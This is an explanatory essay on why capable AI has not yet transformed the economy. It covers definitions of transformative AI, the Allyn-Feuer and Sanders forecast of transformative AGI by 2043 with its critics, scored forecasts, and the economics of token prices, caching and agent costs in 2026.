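# From AI That Can Be Built to AI That Transforms Civilisation: Running Cost, Reliability, Deployment and Physical Integration

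## Capability, deployment and transformation

Between September and November 2026, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, two of the most famous problems in mathematics, as Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). A mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude solved the Riemann hypothesis. That November, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), staff economists at the US Federal Reserve, found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effects on aggregate productivity growth appeared small so far. They had mostly finished their analysis by June.

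The two findings do not conflict. A proof is complete once a checker accepts it, but productivity, which the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) defines as output per unit of input, rises only when many people get more out of the labour and equipment they have. That requires money, trust in the results, changed routines and often new machinery.

Buildable AI is AI whose required capabilities developers can reach with known or foreseeable methods, whatever it costs to run and whether or not anyone uses it. Transformative AI is AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Whether an AI is transformative depends on its effect on history, so tests of the machine alone cannot settle the question. The better-known term artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine able to perform any intellectual task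 that a human can. Like buildable AI, it is defined by capability rather than by historical effect.

### What counts as transformative

The comparison with the two revolutions goes back to Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, who was then choosing causes for the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy. He wanted a yardstick for importance, meaning how many people a development would affect and how deeply, and he picked the two changes that he believed had permanently altered the nature of civilisation. His short definition is AI that "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than)" either of them. Since that leaves a great deal to judgement, he added a longer definition, which a system meets if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

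- It can fulfil all the necessary functions of human scientists, unaided, in developing some other technology that later gets the main credit for such a transition.
- It can perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.
- It is itself a technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

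Karnofsky thought that a system meeting the longer definition would quite likely meet the short one, though neither, he noted, strictly implies the other. Only the description about jobs includes a price, and only it could be checked in advance, by testing what a system can do and measuring what it costs. The others can be applied only after a revolution has happened, because they require the technology to have caused one. Fixing the year at 2016 also matters, because people move to new tasks as machines take over old ones, so a share of *current* tasks would keep changing.

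Readers tend to underrate the size of the change meant by "transformative AI". Open Philanthropy later published a clarifying note because most newcomers misunderstood the definition, perhaps confusing it with popular talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". The note charts six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The shift that followed the first industrial revolution is much larger than anything around the Black Death, the two world wars or the supposed second and third industrial revolutions. A footnote adds that by 1810 the eventual effect of the industrial revolution may have been all but guaranteed, although most of it had yet to arrive. By the same logic, AI could already have set off a transformation that does not yet appear in any productivity figure. That is possible, but the claim is very hard to test while the change is under way.

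Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, considered the existing definitions ambiguous and proposed three levels. All three involve "practically irreversible change", which no group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo, but they differ in how large the change is and how many aspects of life it affects. *Narrowly transformative* AI could irreversibly alter one domain, as nuclear weapons altered warfare; their AI example is swarms of autonomous drones. *Transformative* AI could alter most important aspects of life, as electricity did, and a key sign of it would be a pervasive rise in productivity. They suggest systems that let people operate machines through ordinary language as an example. *Radically transformative* AI would also shift the basic measures of human progress and well-being, on the scale of the agricultural or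 industrial revolution, and might consist of systems that together perform most economically relevant tasks. Karnofsky's definition corresponds only to the radical level, and it is simplest to reserve the word "transformative" for that level.

Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use a definition from the economist Richard Lipsey and his co-authors, in which such a technology starts with much room for improvement and eventually becomes widely used, for many purposes, with many spillovers into other activities. The steam engine and the computer meet this definition, but nuclear weapons do not because they have very few uses, even though they remade relations between great powers. Carollo and colleagues apply a similar test, which requires wide diffusion, knock-on innovations and continued improvement in the core technology, and conclude that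 AI appears to meet all three criteria. So the AI of 2026 already resembles electricity in kind, but its measured effect on the economy is far smaller.

Economists have also tried to replace the historical comparison with a number. According to a summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, sets the threshold at AI that raises the growth of total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital together) to at least three to five times its historical average. If that average were 1 per cent a year, the threshold would be 3 to 5 per cent. After twenty years of growth at those rates, the same labour and capital would produce 81 to 165 per cent more output, compared with 22 per cent more at the old rate.

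*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on economic growth and the risk of human extinction, instead defines transformative AI by ability. The term refers to algorithms that allow unaided machines to do every economically valuable task better than humans and so, "if implemented", to automate all human labour. The definition does not depend on whether anyone implements them or could afford to.

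The choice among these definitions changes the verdict on the same system, as three imaginary cases show.

| Test in the definition | Does every job better than people, at a thousand times their pay | Does the same at a tenth of their pay, but nobody has adopted it | Gives one government permanent surveillance of its citizens and adds nothing to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change on the scale of the industrial revolution (Karnofsky's short definition) | No | Not yet | Only if the political change is that large |
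| Most 2016 jobs, at human cost (one part of his longer definition) | No | Yes | No |
| Every valuable task, "if implemented" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Productivity growth three to five times the average | No | Not yet | No |
| Potential for practically irreversible change | Arguable, since it depends on costs falling | Yes, at the radical level | Yes, at the narrow level |

The definitions differ most on the cheap system that nobody has adopted. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone would count it because they define every level by *potential*, arguing that nobody can be certain beforehand which systems will bring about a given change. That is reasonable for people who must prepare in advance, but it gives an idle system the same label as one that has remade the economy. Anyone who wants to know why the first has not become the second needs separate words for them.

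### From a model to a changed economy

In most current AI, developers build a *model*, usually a large language model. This is a program whose behaviour comes from billions of adjustable numbers rather than rules written by a programmer. It reads and writes text in *tokens*, each of which may be a short word or part of a longer one. The model predicts the next token, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is finished.

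*Training* means fitting the model's numbers. The developer runs the model on enormous amounts of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually follow, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the errors. In later rounds, the developer rewards answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. The initial training of a single leading model can use tens of thousands of interconnected graphics chips, according to Carollo and colleagues. *Inference* means running the trained model to get an output. A developer pays to train a model once, but somebody pays for inference every time the model is used. Providers commonly charge by the token, both for text the model reads and for text it writes.

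An *agent* is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and reading their results. Given a faulty program to repair, an agent might search the files, change a line, run the tests, read the error message and try again. Each step uses more tokens, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. A model that answers single questions cheaply and well may therefore be expensive or unreliable as an agent on a job that would take a person a week.

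Even a reliable agent changes little until people use it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology", divide the path into invention, innovation and diffusion. A review of their work, published on the legal scholarship site Jotwell, illustrates these stages with an example from law. Creating the next version of a language model is invention, building a better legal research tool on top of it is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool en masse is diffusion. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption and adaptation. In his software example, the language model leads to a code editor with AI built in, then to individuals making simple apps for themselves, and finally to extreme personalisation.

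Each stage needs its own measure, and a high score at one is weak evidence of success at the next. Developers measure invention with benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems. Mathematics has an even cleaner test, because a computer can check proofs. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof of that hypothesis a day after its release. Innovation is harder to score. Narayanan warns that evaluating a model does not establish whether products made from it are useful. For example, a lawyer also needs the legal tool to cover the right jurisdiction, fit the way the firm works and give citations that someone can check.

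The usual measure of diffusion is the share of firms or people using AI, which does not distinguish light use from heavy use. A company where one employee has tried a chatbot and a company that has rebuilt its work around agents may both count as adopters. Carollo and colleagues report that adoption in the United States is rising fast, but that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

Adoption is also different from output. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) treats AI investment, use by firms and the electricity demand of data centres as preconditions for a deeper reorganisation, and does not infer productivity gains from them. Any gains may also take time to appear in the statistics. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) recounts the "productivity J-curve" of Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, in which a general-purpose technology can require large investments in organisation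 and know-how, which official figures at first leave out, before measured gains appear. A small measured effect in 2026 is therefore what one would expect from either a modest technology or the early years of a very large change, so the aggregate figure cannot show which is under way.

The stages also overlap. Developers release new models while firms are still adapting to old ones, and Carollo and colleagues judge that AI tools already seem to be speeding up research and development. As AI spreads among researchers, it can then lead to the next invention sooner, even if hospitals and building sites have barely begun to adopt it.

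### What lies in between

The first part of the gap between AI that can be built and AI that transforms civilisation is running cost, including how it compares with a human wage, because a capability that nobody can afford stays in the laboratory. The second is errors and the cost of finding them. In science, the gap also depends on whether AI produces new ideas or recombines existing ones, and on how long experiments and trials take to turn ideas into results. Chips, electricity and robots set the physical limits. Firms and regulated professions also have to adopt the technology, and slow tasks hold back the growth of a whole economy. A few effects may skip much of this sequence because they need only a handful of users.

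Researchers disagree about how wide the gap between capability and transformation is, and much of the disagreement is about whether more intelligence can shorten the slow steps. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarises Narayanan's view that the impacts of advanced AI will unfold slowly even if they are transformative. The economist Ben Jones finds that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would constrain innovation even if machine intelligence were unlimited, according to Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*.

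The other view is that the gap is narrow. Agrawal and colleagues themselves suggest that an inflection point is near, and that AI matching or exceeding people in virtually all cognitive domains could arrive within a decade and make intelligence abundant. *The Economics of p(doom)* explains how this could speed up growth. A society can keep increasing the number of computers per person, but not the number of brains. Once computers perform all essential cognitive tasks, output growth could therefore rise towards the 20 to 30 per cent a year at which computing power has historically grown, unless energy or the limits of chip-making slow it down.

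## Forecasts that multiply the conditions

One way to estimate the gap is to list everything that must happen before AI can do most of the world's work, give each condition a probability, and multiply the probabilities. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders did this for an Open Philanthropy contest in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) and got 0.4 per cent.

The contest asked about AI that people can train quickly and affordably to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this transformative AGI. This definition is stricter than the similar part of Karnofsky's longer definition, which required only a majority of jobs or wages. It excludes a superhuman system that costs more than the workers it would replace, and a cheap system that does some jobs very well and others badly. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected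 stunning advances in AI over the following twenty years, and thought AGI without the cost limit was much more likely by 2043 than transformative AGI.

### The ten conditions

Each probability in their list assumes that the world has met the earlier conditions or is on course to meet them. The last column gives the running product of these probabilities.

| Condition, by 2043 | Probability | Product so far |
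|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Inference costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Industry invents cheap, good robots and builds them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
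| Wars do not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The first two multiplications are 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 and 0.24 × 0.16 = 0.038. Running cost lowers the total more than any other condition. If that condition were certain to be met, the final answer would be 2.5 per cent. As Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit, multiplying this many conditions gives a low answer even when each is likely. For example, ten conditions at 80 per cent each multiply to 11 per cent.

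The limit of $25 an hour quantifies "human cost". An employer gains nothing by replacing a worker with a machine that does the same job for more money. At $1,000 an hour, even a superhuman system would take over only the few tasks where its extra ability was worth the price.

To estimate the chance of getting below that limit, they started with the brain, which they put at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ arithmetic operations a second. They allowed for early AGI needing anywhere from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁵. Chips and software together would then have to become at least 100,000 times more efficient, and the 16 per cent is their estimate of the chance that this happens.

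The condition about learning speed is less obvious. A program can master the board game Go in days because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and score every result immediately. Driving takes longer to learn because traffic simulations are imperfect and mistakes on real roads can cause collisions. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected many jobs to resemble driving. If the algorithms arrived only in the late 2030s, too little time might be left to train them on everything people do.

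The last five conditions concern delay past 2043, and a war or pandemic could occur without causing such a delay. For example, the forecast puts the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40 per cent, but the chance that war derails progress at 30 per cent.

### The arithmetic of linked conditions

The probability that two conditions both hold is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

where the last term is the probability of B in those cases where A holds. Using the plain probability of B instead is correct only if A makes no difference to B.

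An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose AI research is equally likely to go fast or slowly, and that cheap inference and plentiful chips each have an 80 per cent chance if it goes fast and a 20 per cent chance if it goes slowly. Each then has a 50 per cent chance overall, so someone who treated them as independent would put the chance of getting both at 25 per cent. The correct figure is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 34 per cent, because cheap inference is a sign that research went fast, which raises the chance of plentiful chips to 68 per cent. With ten such conditions, treating them as independent gives 0.1 per cent, while the correct figure is 5.4 per cent, about 55 times higher.

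Links between the conditions can also lower the product. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that a world close to transformative AGI would face higher risks of regulation, war and engineered pandemics than one where AI had stalled.

They knew the rule and tried to follow it. Their 46 per cent for chips and power assumes a world that is already building factories and power stations far faster than in 2023, and they would otherwise have given a much lower figure. So the dispute is over whether they raised the later probabilities enough, and whether the problem should be described as ten separate conditions at all.

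### Objections and replies

The two authors also posted a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, and answered critics there at length. Several commenters raised the "multiple-stage fallacy", the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for making an outcome look improbable by splitting it into many stages. One commenter pointed out that businesses use the same method, with fair success, to estimate how many potential customers will complete every step to a purchase. The label alone proves little, and the critics' more specific complaints carry more weight.

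One objection was that the conditions share causes and can make up for each other. Better algorithms need fewer chips, for instance, and more capable AI can work with cruder robots. A critic whom Allyn-Feuer and Sanders address as Paul compared the method to asking whether the sum of five random quantities will be above average and answering 1 in 32, as if each of the five had to be above average. The correct answer, for quantities that vary symmetrically, is 1 in 2. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had multiplied conditional probabilities, and that their estimate for chips already averaged over a wide range of computing needs. The averaging answers part of the objection, but the use of conditional probabilities does not, because even correct ones give too low a total if a shortfall on one condition can be offset by a better result on another.

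Paul also disputed the comparison with the brain. He argued that if driving uses about 1 per cent of a brain, the authors' figures imply that it should take 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations a second, yet self-driving cars were managing with about 10¹⁴. The authors called this an "excellent argument" but replied that the cars still coped badly with unfamiliar places and rare events. They said that lowering the brain figure by a factor of 10 to 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the probability of meeting the cost condition, which would put their final answer between 0.65 and 0.9 per cent, still below 1 per cent.

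The two sides disagreed more deeply about how much AI would help to meet the later conditions. The critics expected AI to speed up research on chips, robots and AI itself well before it could do every job. The authors agreed, but expected other shortages to limit the gain. If AI did half the work at OpenAI, which they guessed had 400 employees, the staff could do the work of 800 but would still need computers for their experiments. The world already has millions of clever people whom nobody pays to do AI research, so they thought money was scarcer than talent. Another commenter answered that a digital worker at a human wage would be worth far more than another employee, because it could work around the clock and pass on what it learned to its copies. Both sides accepted that their main disagreement was over how fast AI would improve itself.

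The list also omits some routes to success, because it includes five kinds of bad luck and no good luck. One commenter added three fortunate shocks, or "rerailments": an international race to build AGI, scientific breakthroughs by an expensive superintelligence, and an investment boom. At 5 per cent each, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95³, or 14 per cent. Adding that to the original calculation raises the total from 0.4 to about 14 per cent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had given no explicit probability to such scenarios, and called it "very reasonable" to do so. The commenter conceded that a world decades away from success would be hard to rescue. Even at 1 per cent each, however, the total would be about 3 per cent. An estimate that changes this much when someone adds three plausible events is a poor guide to the exact odds, though the list is still useful for finding out where two people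 disagree.

Some critics wanted a different question. One argued that the contest was about threats to human survival, which an expensive AGI without robots might pose. Removing the conditions on cost and robots gives 4 per cent, and removing those on chips and power as well gives 9 per cent. The probability also rises with later dates. The paper's estimate for 2100 was 41 per cent, and one author guessed about 3 per cent for 2053. The paper's case for a very low number therefore rests mostly on twenty years being too short.

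### How recent forecasts turned out

Three years later, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored his own and other people's predictions against 18 months of progress. He did not score Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's predictions, but several of his measures are relevant to their first three conditions.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
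| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, as measured by the evaluation group METR | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
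| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months typically took six to eighteen. Todd predicted faster progress than most forecasters on both benchmarks, but his predictions were still far too low. Revenue is the one measure he may have overestimated, with a median prediction of $225 billion by the end of 2026.

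Todd attributes his errors partly to distrusting the faster pace of AI progress that began in 2024. He often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster pace continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. When progress multiplies a score by a steady factor, going from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20, so a low score can become a high one quickly.

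Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by this point. They could badly underestimate what AI would be able to do and still be right about how little the economy would change in the meantime.

### The conditions in December 2026

The deadline for the ten conditions is 2043, so none can have failed yet. The first three are much further along than they were in 2023, but none of the ten is fully met.

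- **Algorithms:** open, with rapid progress. AI can now solve famous problems in mathematics, but the condition covers nearly every human task, including physical ones.
- **Fast learning:** met for much of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer at once. It remains open for skills that need slow or costly feedback from the real world, such as teaching children to swim, which was one of the authors' own examples.
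- **Running cost:** met for some tasks and open for work as a whole. In 2023 a commenter could already point out that GPT-4 produced text far more cheaply than a writer on $25 an hour.
- **Robots, chips and power:** open. People still do most physical work, and nobody knows how much computing power it would take to do nearly every job.
- **Regulation, AI-caused delay, war, pandemics and depressions:** none had derailed progress by late 2026, but each has another sixteen years in which it could.

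One author also proposed an earlier test. If self-driving taxis were common across the United States by 2030 but rare elsewhere, that would fit their view. If the cars could instead quickly learn the signs and rules of new places and spread to every country, that would be strong evidence that AGI was closer than they thought.

Benchmarks and revenue bear on only part of this list. A score of 94 per cent on FrontierMath is evidence about algorithms but has little bearing on robots or power stations. Revenue shows that customers find AI worth paying for, often to help the workers they already have, but not that AI can replace those workers at a lower cost. Revenue of $100 billion a year is also less than 0.1 per cent of world output, which exceeds $100 trillion.

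Taking the results of 2026 as proof that the algorithms and fast learning will arrive in time, while leaving the other eight probabilities unchanged, raises the estimate from 0.4 to 1.7 per cent. Treating cheap inference as certain too raises it to 10 per cent. But the remaining probabilities should also change, by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's own reasoning. They rated the shocks as dangerous partly because they expected transformative AGI, if it came at all, to come just before the deadline, when a delay of a few years could push it past 2043. If the software is ready by the early 2030s, a war that cut off Taiwan's chip factories for a few years would be much less likely to make it miss the deadline, and industry would have about a decade to build the robots, chip factories and power stations.

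## The price of running a model

The requirement that inference be cheap lowered Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast more than any other condition. By late 2026 token prices were falling, but some companies were spending thousands of dollars per employee a month on AI, partly because a single task can now take millions of tokens. The price of a token also differs from the provider's cost of producing it, which is mostly a trade secret.

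### What happens when a model answers

The provider's computers first split the prompt into tokens and run them through the model. For each token, the chips carry out roughly two arithmetic operations for every number in the model that they use. If a model uses 100 billion numbers per token, reading a 1,000-token prompt takes about 200 trillion operations. The chips have the whole prompt from the start, so they can process its tokens in parallel. Some designs save arithmetic by using only part of the model for each token. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) gives the example of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion numbers per token, which cuts the arithmetic about eighteenfold.

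A model writes its answer more slowly than it reads the prompt because each new token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chips must fetch the model's weights from memory, and with a single user this takes much longer than the arithmetic. This is the main reason output tokens cost more than input tokens, usually five times as much for the leading models of late 2026.

The system also keeps intermediate results for every token read or written so far, so it doesn't have to recompute them at each step. This key-value cache grows with the length of the text and takes up memory that could otherwise serve other users. Google charges developers separately for such memory. Keeping a long document ready for Gemini 3.8 Flash costs $0.50 an hour per million tokens stored, a rate due to double in January 2027.

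Providers make this affordable by batching, which means fetching the model's numbers once and using them to produce the next token for many users at the same time. Suppose a group of chips costs $20 an hour and generates 50 tokens a second for one user. It produces 180,000 tokens an hour, at $111 per million. If the same chips serve 100 users at 40 tokens a second each, they produce 14.4 million tokens an hour, at $1.39 per million. Each user waits slightly longer, but the cost per token falls by a factor of 80. The gains stop when the users' stored contexts fill the memory or the arithmetic becomes the bottleneck.

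Prices for faster and slower service reflect the same trade-off. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists jobs that can wait at half the standard price, and fast mode at double the standard price for most models. A provider can run jobs that can wait on chips that would otherwise be idle, but fewer requests can share a chip when answers must be fast.

Most of the $20 in the example pays for hardware. If the chips and their cooling draw 10 kilowatts, and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the power costs $1 an hour. The rest covers the chips, the building and the staff, and the provider owes nearly all of it even if it has no customers. An underused data centre therefore produces expensive tokens even if its chips are very efficient.

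### Why reasoning and agents use so many tokens

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and these steps can be many times longer than the answer. Google Cloud bills them at the same rate as the answer. OpenAI notes that raising the reasoning effort setting does not change a model's price per token but can change the number of tokens, and therefore the total cost.

Agents add a second multiplier. The model retains nothing between calls, so the software around it sends the whole conversation again at every step, including the files and error messages from earlier steps. As Oz, in *How to Cut Claude Token Costs*, puts it, the bill grows with the square of the length of the session. If each step adds *k* tokens to the conversation, then over *n* steps the model reads

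k × (1 + 2 + … + n) = k × n(n + 1) / 2

If each step adds 2,000 tokens and the model rereads the whole session every time, it reads 110,000 tokens over ten steps and 10.1 million over a hundred. A session ten times as long therefore requires about 92 times as much reading.

Caching makes most of this rereading cheap, because the provider can reuse stored results for text that has not changed. At OpenAI's late-November rates for GPT-6.2 Astra, new input costs $8 per million tokens and cached input costs $0.40. Without caching, the reading in the hundred-step session would cost $81. With caching, the 200,000 new tokens cost $1.60 and the 9.9 million repeated tokens cost $3.96, for a total of $5.56. The reading in the ten-step session costs about $0.20, so even with caching, ten times as many steps cost 28 times as much.

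The consultancy Gartner (2026) estimates that agents need 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chatbot. Individual sessions can fall well outside that range, since an agent that gets stuck may reread the same files for hours before it stops.

### The token bill

A customer's total spending is the product of three numbers:

bill = price per token × tokens per task × number of tasks

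Suppose a company pays $10 per million tokens and uses 100,000 tokens per task, so each task costs $1. The price then falls by 80 per cent, to $2 per million, but the company switches from a chatbot to an agent that uses 1 million tokens per task, so the cost per task doubles to $2. If the agent is useful enough that the company gives it 3,000 tasks a month instead of 1,000, the monthly bill rises from $1,000 to $6,000.

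Something similar happened across the market in late 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026), customers used 79 per cent more paid tokens in November than in October and paid an average of 39 per cent less per token. Allowing for rounding, these figures are consistent with the reported 8 per cent rise in spending (1.79 × 0.61 ≈ 1.09).

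A bill can rise without AI becoming less economical. The company in the example may be using the agent for work the chatbot could not do. To find out whether AI is getting cheaper, one has to compare the cost of work of the same quality over time.

### How fast a given performance gets cheaper

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, did this with benchmarks. They collected token prices from archived copies of a price-comparison site, covering April 2024 to October 2025, and used the cheapest provider's price for each model. The research organisation Epoch AI had recorded each model's scores and token use. They multiplied tokens by prices to get the cost of running a whole benchmark. The largest sample, for the science questions in GPQA Diamond, had 138 prices for 93 models, and the smallest, for the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, had 21 prices for 19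 models.

They then fitted this equation separately for each benchmark:

log(cost of running the benchmark) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time

The logit of a score *s* is ln(s / (1 − s)). On this scale, a rise from 90 to 95 per cent is a bigger step than one from 50 to 55, which suits tests where the last few questions are the hardest. The term with *b* accounts for better models costing more. The coefficient *c* is the yearly change in the log of the cost at a fixed score. With natural logarithms, a *c* of −1.67 means that the cost falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

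Their main results cover only models on the price frontier, which are those for which no earlier model was both cheaper to run and better. The table shows how many times cheaper it became each year to reach a given score.

| Benchmark | Frontier models | 90% confidence interval | Frontier, open-weight only | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
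| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32.2 | Too few models | 1.6 |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise the result as a price that falls by a factor of five to ten each year. The estimate is solid for science and mathematics, but for software it is so uncertain that it is compatible with no fall at all. This uncertainty matters because companies use agents most for software.

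To estimate how much of the fall came from better algorithms, they used open-weight models. Anyone with suitable chips can run these models because their weights are published, so competition should keep prices close to costs. Prices at the open-weight frontier fell about 4.6-fold a year. Hardware costs for a given performance fell by 30 per cent a year, which accounts for a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43. Dividing 4.6 by 1.43 leaves about 3.2, so algorithms made a given score roughly three times cheaper each year. However, this remainder would also include any change in profit margins or in how fully providers used their chips. The estimate also depends on looking only at the frontier. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than hardware alone would explain.

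The cost of running the benchmarks rose for GPQA Diamond and stayed roughly flat for SWE-bench Verified, where testing some models cost thousands of dollars. Gundlach and colleagues attribute this to the use of larger models and longer reasoning to reach higher scores, which used up the savings.

Epoch AI had earlier found that the price of matching a given model's score fell much faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of 40 a year, compared with 5.3 for the same benchmark in Gundlach and colleagues' study.

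The biggest difference is that Epoch AI compared prices per token, while Gundlach and colleagues compared the cost of finishing the test. If a new model costs half as much per token but uses ten times as many tokens, the first method shows the price falling by half and the second shows the cost rising fivefold. Gundlach and colleagues also started later, after some of the steepest early price cuts, and included nearly ten times as many models per benchmark.

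Very high annual rates can also come from extrapolating short periods. In Epoch AI's data, the cheapest model that matched GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond cost $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024 and $0.12 in December. The price fell 62-fold in seven months, and at that pace it would fall more than a thousandfold in a year. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were the most recent and might not last. The five-to-tenfold figure is the better guide to what a task will cost, because it includes the extra tokens.

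If that pace continued and the job stayed the same, a job that costs $1,000 in tokens today would cost between $1 and $8 in three years. The price of the best available model has not fallen so steadily. Du sorted models by price and found that the cheap ones halved in price about every 1.1 years, while flagship prices showed no clear trend. The sorting partly explains this, because a model that drops below $5 per million input tokens no longer counts as a flagship. But OpenAI's price list shows a similar pattern. Per million input tokens, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 cost $30, o1-pro $150, GPT-5 $1.25 and GPT-6 Astra, in 2026, $10.

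### Prices and bills in late 2026

These are the developers' standard list prices in early December 2026, in dollars per million tokens. OpenAI's prices come from its rate card for enterprise customers who pay by the token.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 8.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 8.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 |
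| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

Anthropic and OpenAI charge the same for their best public models, except for cached text. Both recently cut their prices by a fifth. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the previous version's prices as $10 and $50, and OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's most expensive model in the table costs 80 times as much per token as its cheapest, so choosing the right model for a task can save more than years of falling prices would.

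Few companies pay close to $8 per million tokens on average. Ramp, a corporate card and payments firm, tracks what American businesses pay. Its *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports an average of $0.68 per million tokens in September 2026, down 41 per cent from a peak of $1.15 in March. Caching explains much of the gap between these averages and list prices. The Star-Telegram reports that businesses paid $0.62 per million tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in April, against a list price of $3, and attributes the difference to caching. Caching also lowered the price of the hundred-step session described earlier, which came to $0.55 per million tokens ($5.56 for 10.1 million) on a model with a list price of $8.

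This makes the average price a poor measure of progress. It can fall while every list price stays the same, because agents reread more cached text or customers move to smaller models. Customers did move to smaller models in 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports from Ramp's data that the most advanced models' share of usage fell from about 53 per cent in early August to 45 per cent by September, as companies set cheaper models as the default for their staff. Price cuts also lowered the average, including one of 80 per cent for OpenAI's small model GPT-5.6 Luna.

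Spending on AI varies widely between companies. In June, The Next Web's *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month* reported that the top 1 per cent of firms in Ramp's data spent that amount, while the median firm spent $11.38. Spending among the heaviest users had grown by 14.1 per cent in a month. According to TechInformed, Ramp's figures include subscriptions and rented computing power as well as tokens. SemiAnalysis estimates that in February Meta was using 70 trillion tokens a month and spending close to $50,000 or more per employee per year at list prices.

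The top firms' spending reached about $8,000 per employee in July, then fell by nearly 10 per cent in August. Ramp suggests this was partly because prices fell and partly because many engineers were on holiday. In EconoTimes' figures for the wider market, spending grew by 40 per cent in October and 8 per cent in November. Over the year, companies mostly responded to cheaper tokens by using more of them, though some had begun to economise by the summer.

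### Price and cost

All of these figures are prices, which can change even when the cost of running the model doesn't. Until 30 November 2026, Google Cloud sold Gemini 4 Carbon at a promotional $2 for input and $10 for output. The next day both prices doubled, though Google's chips and electricity presumably cost the same as before.

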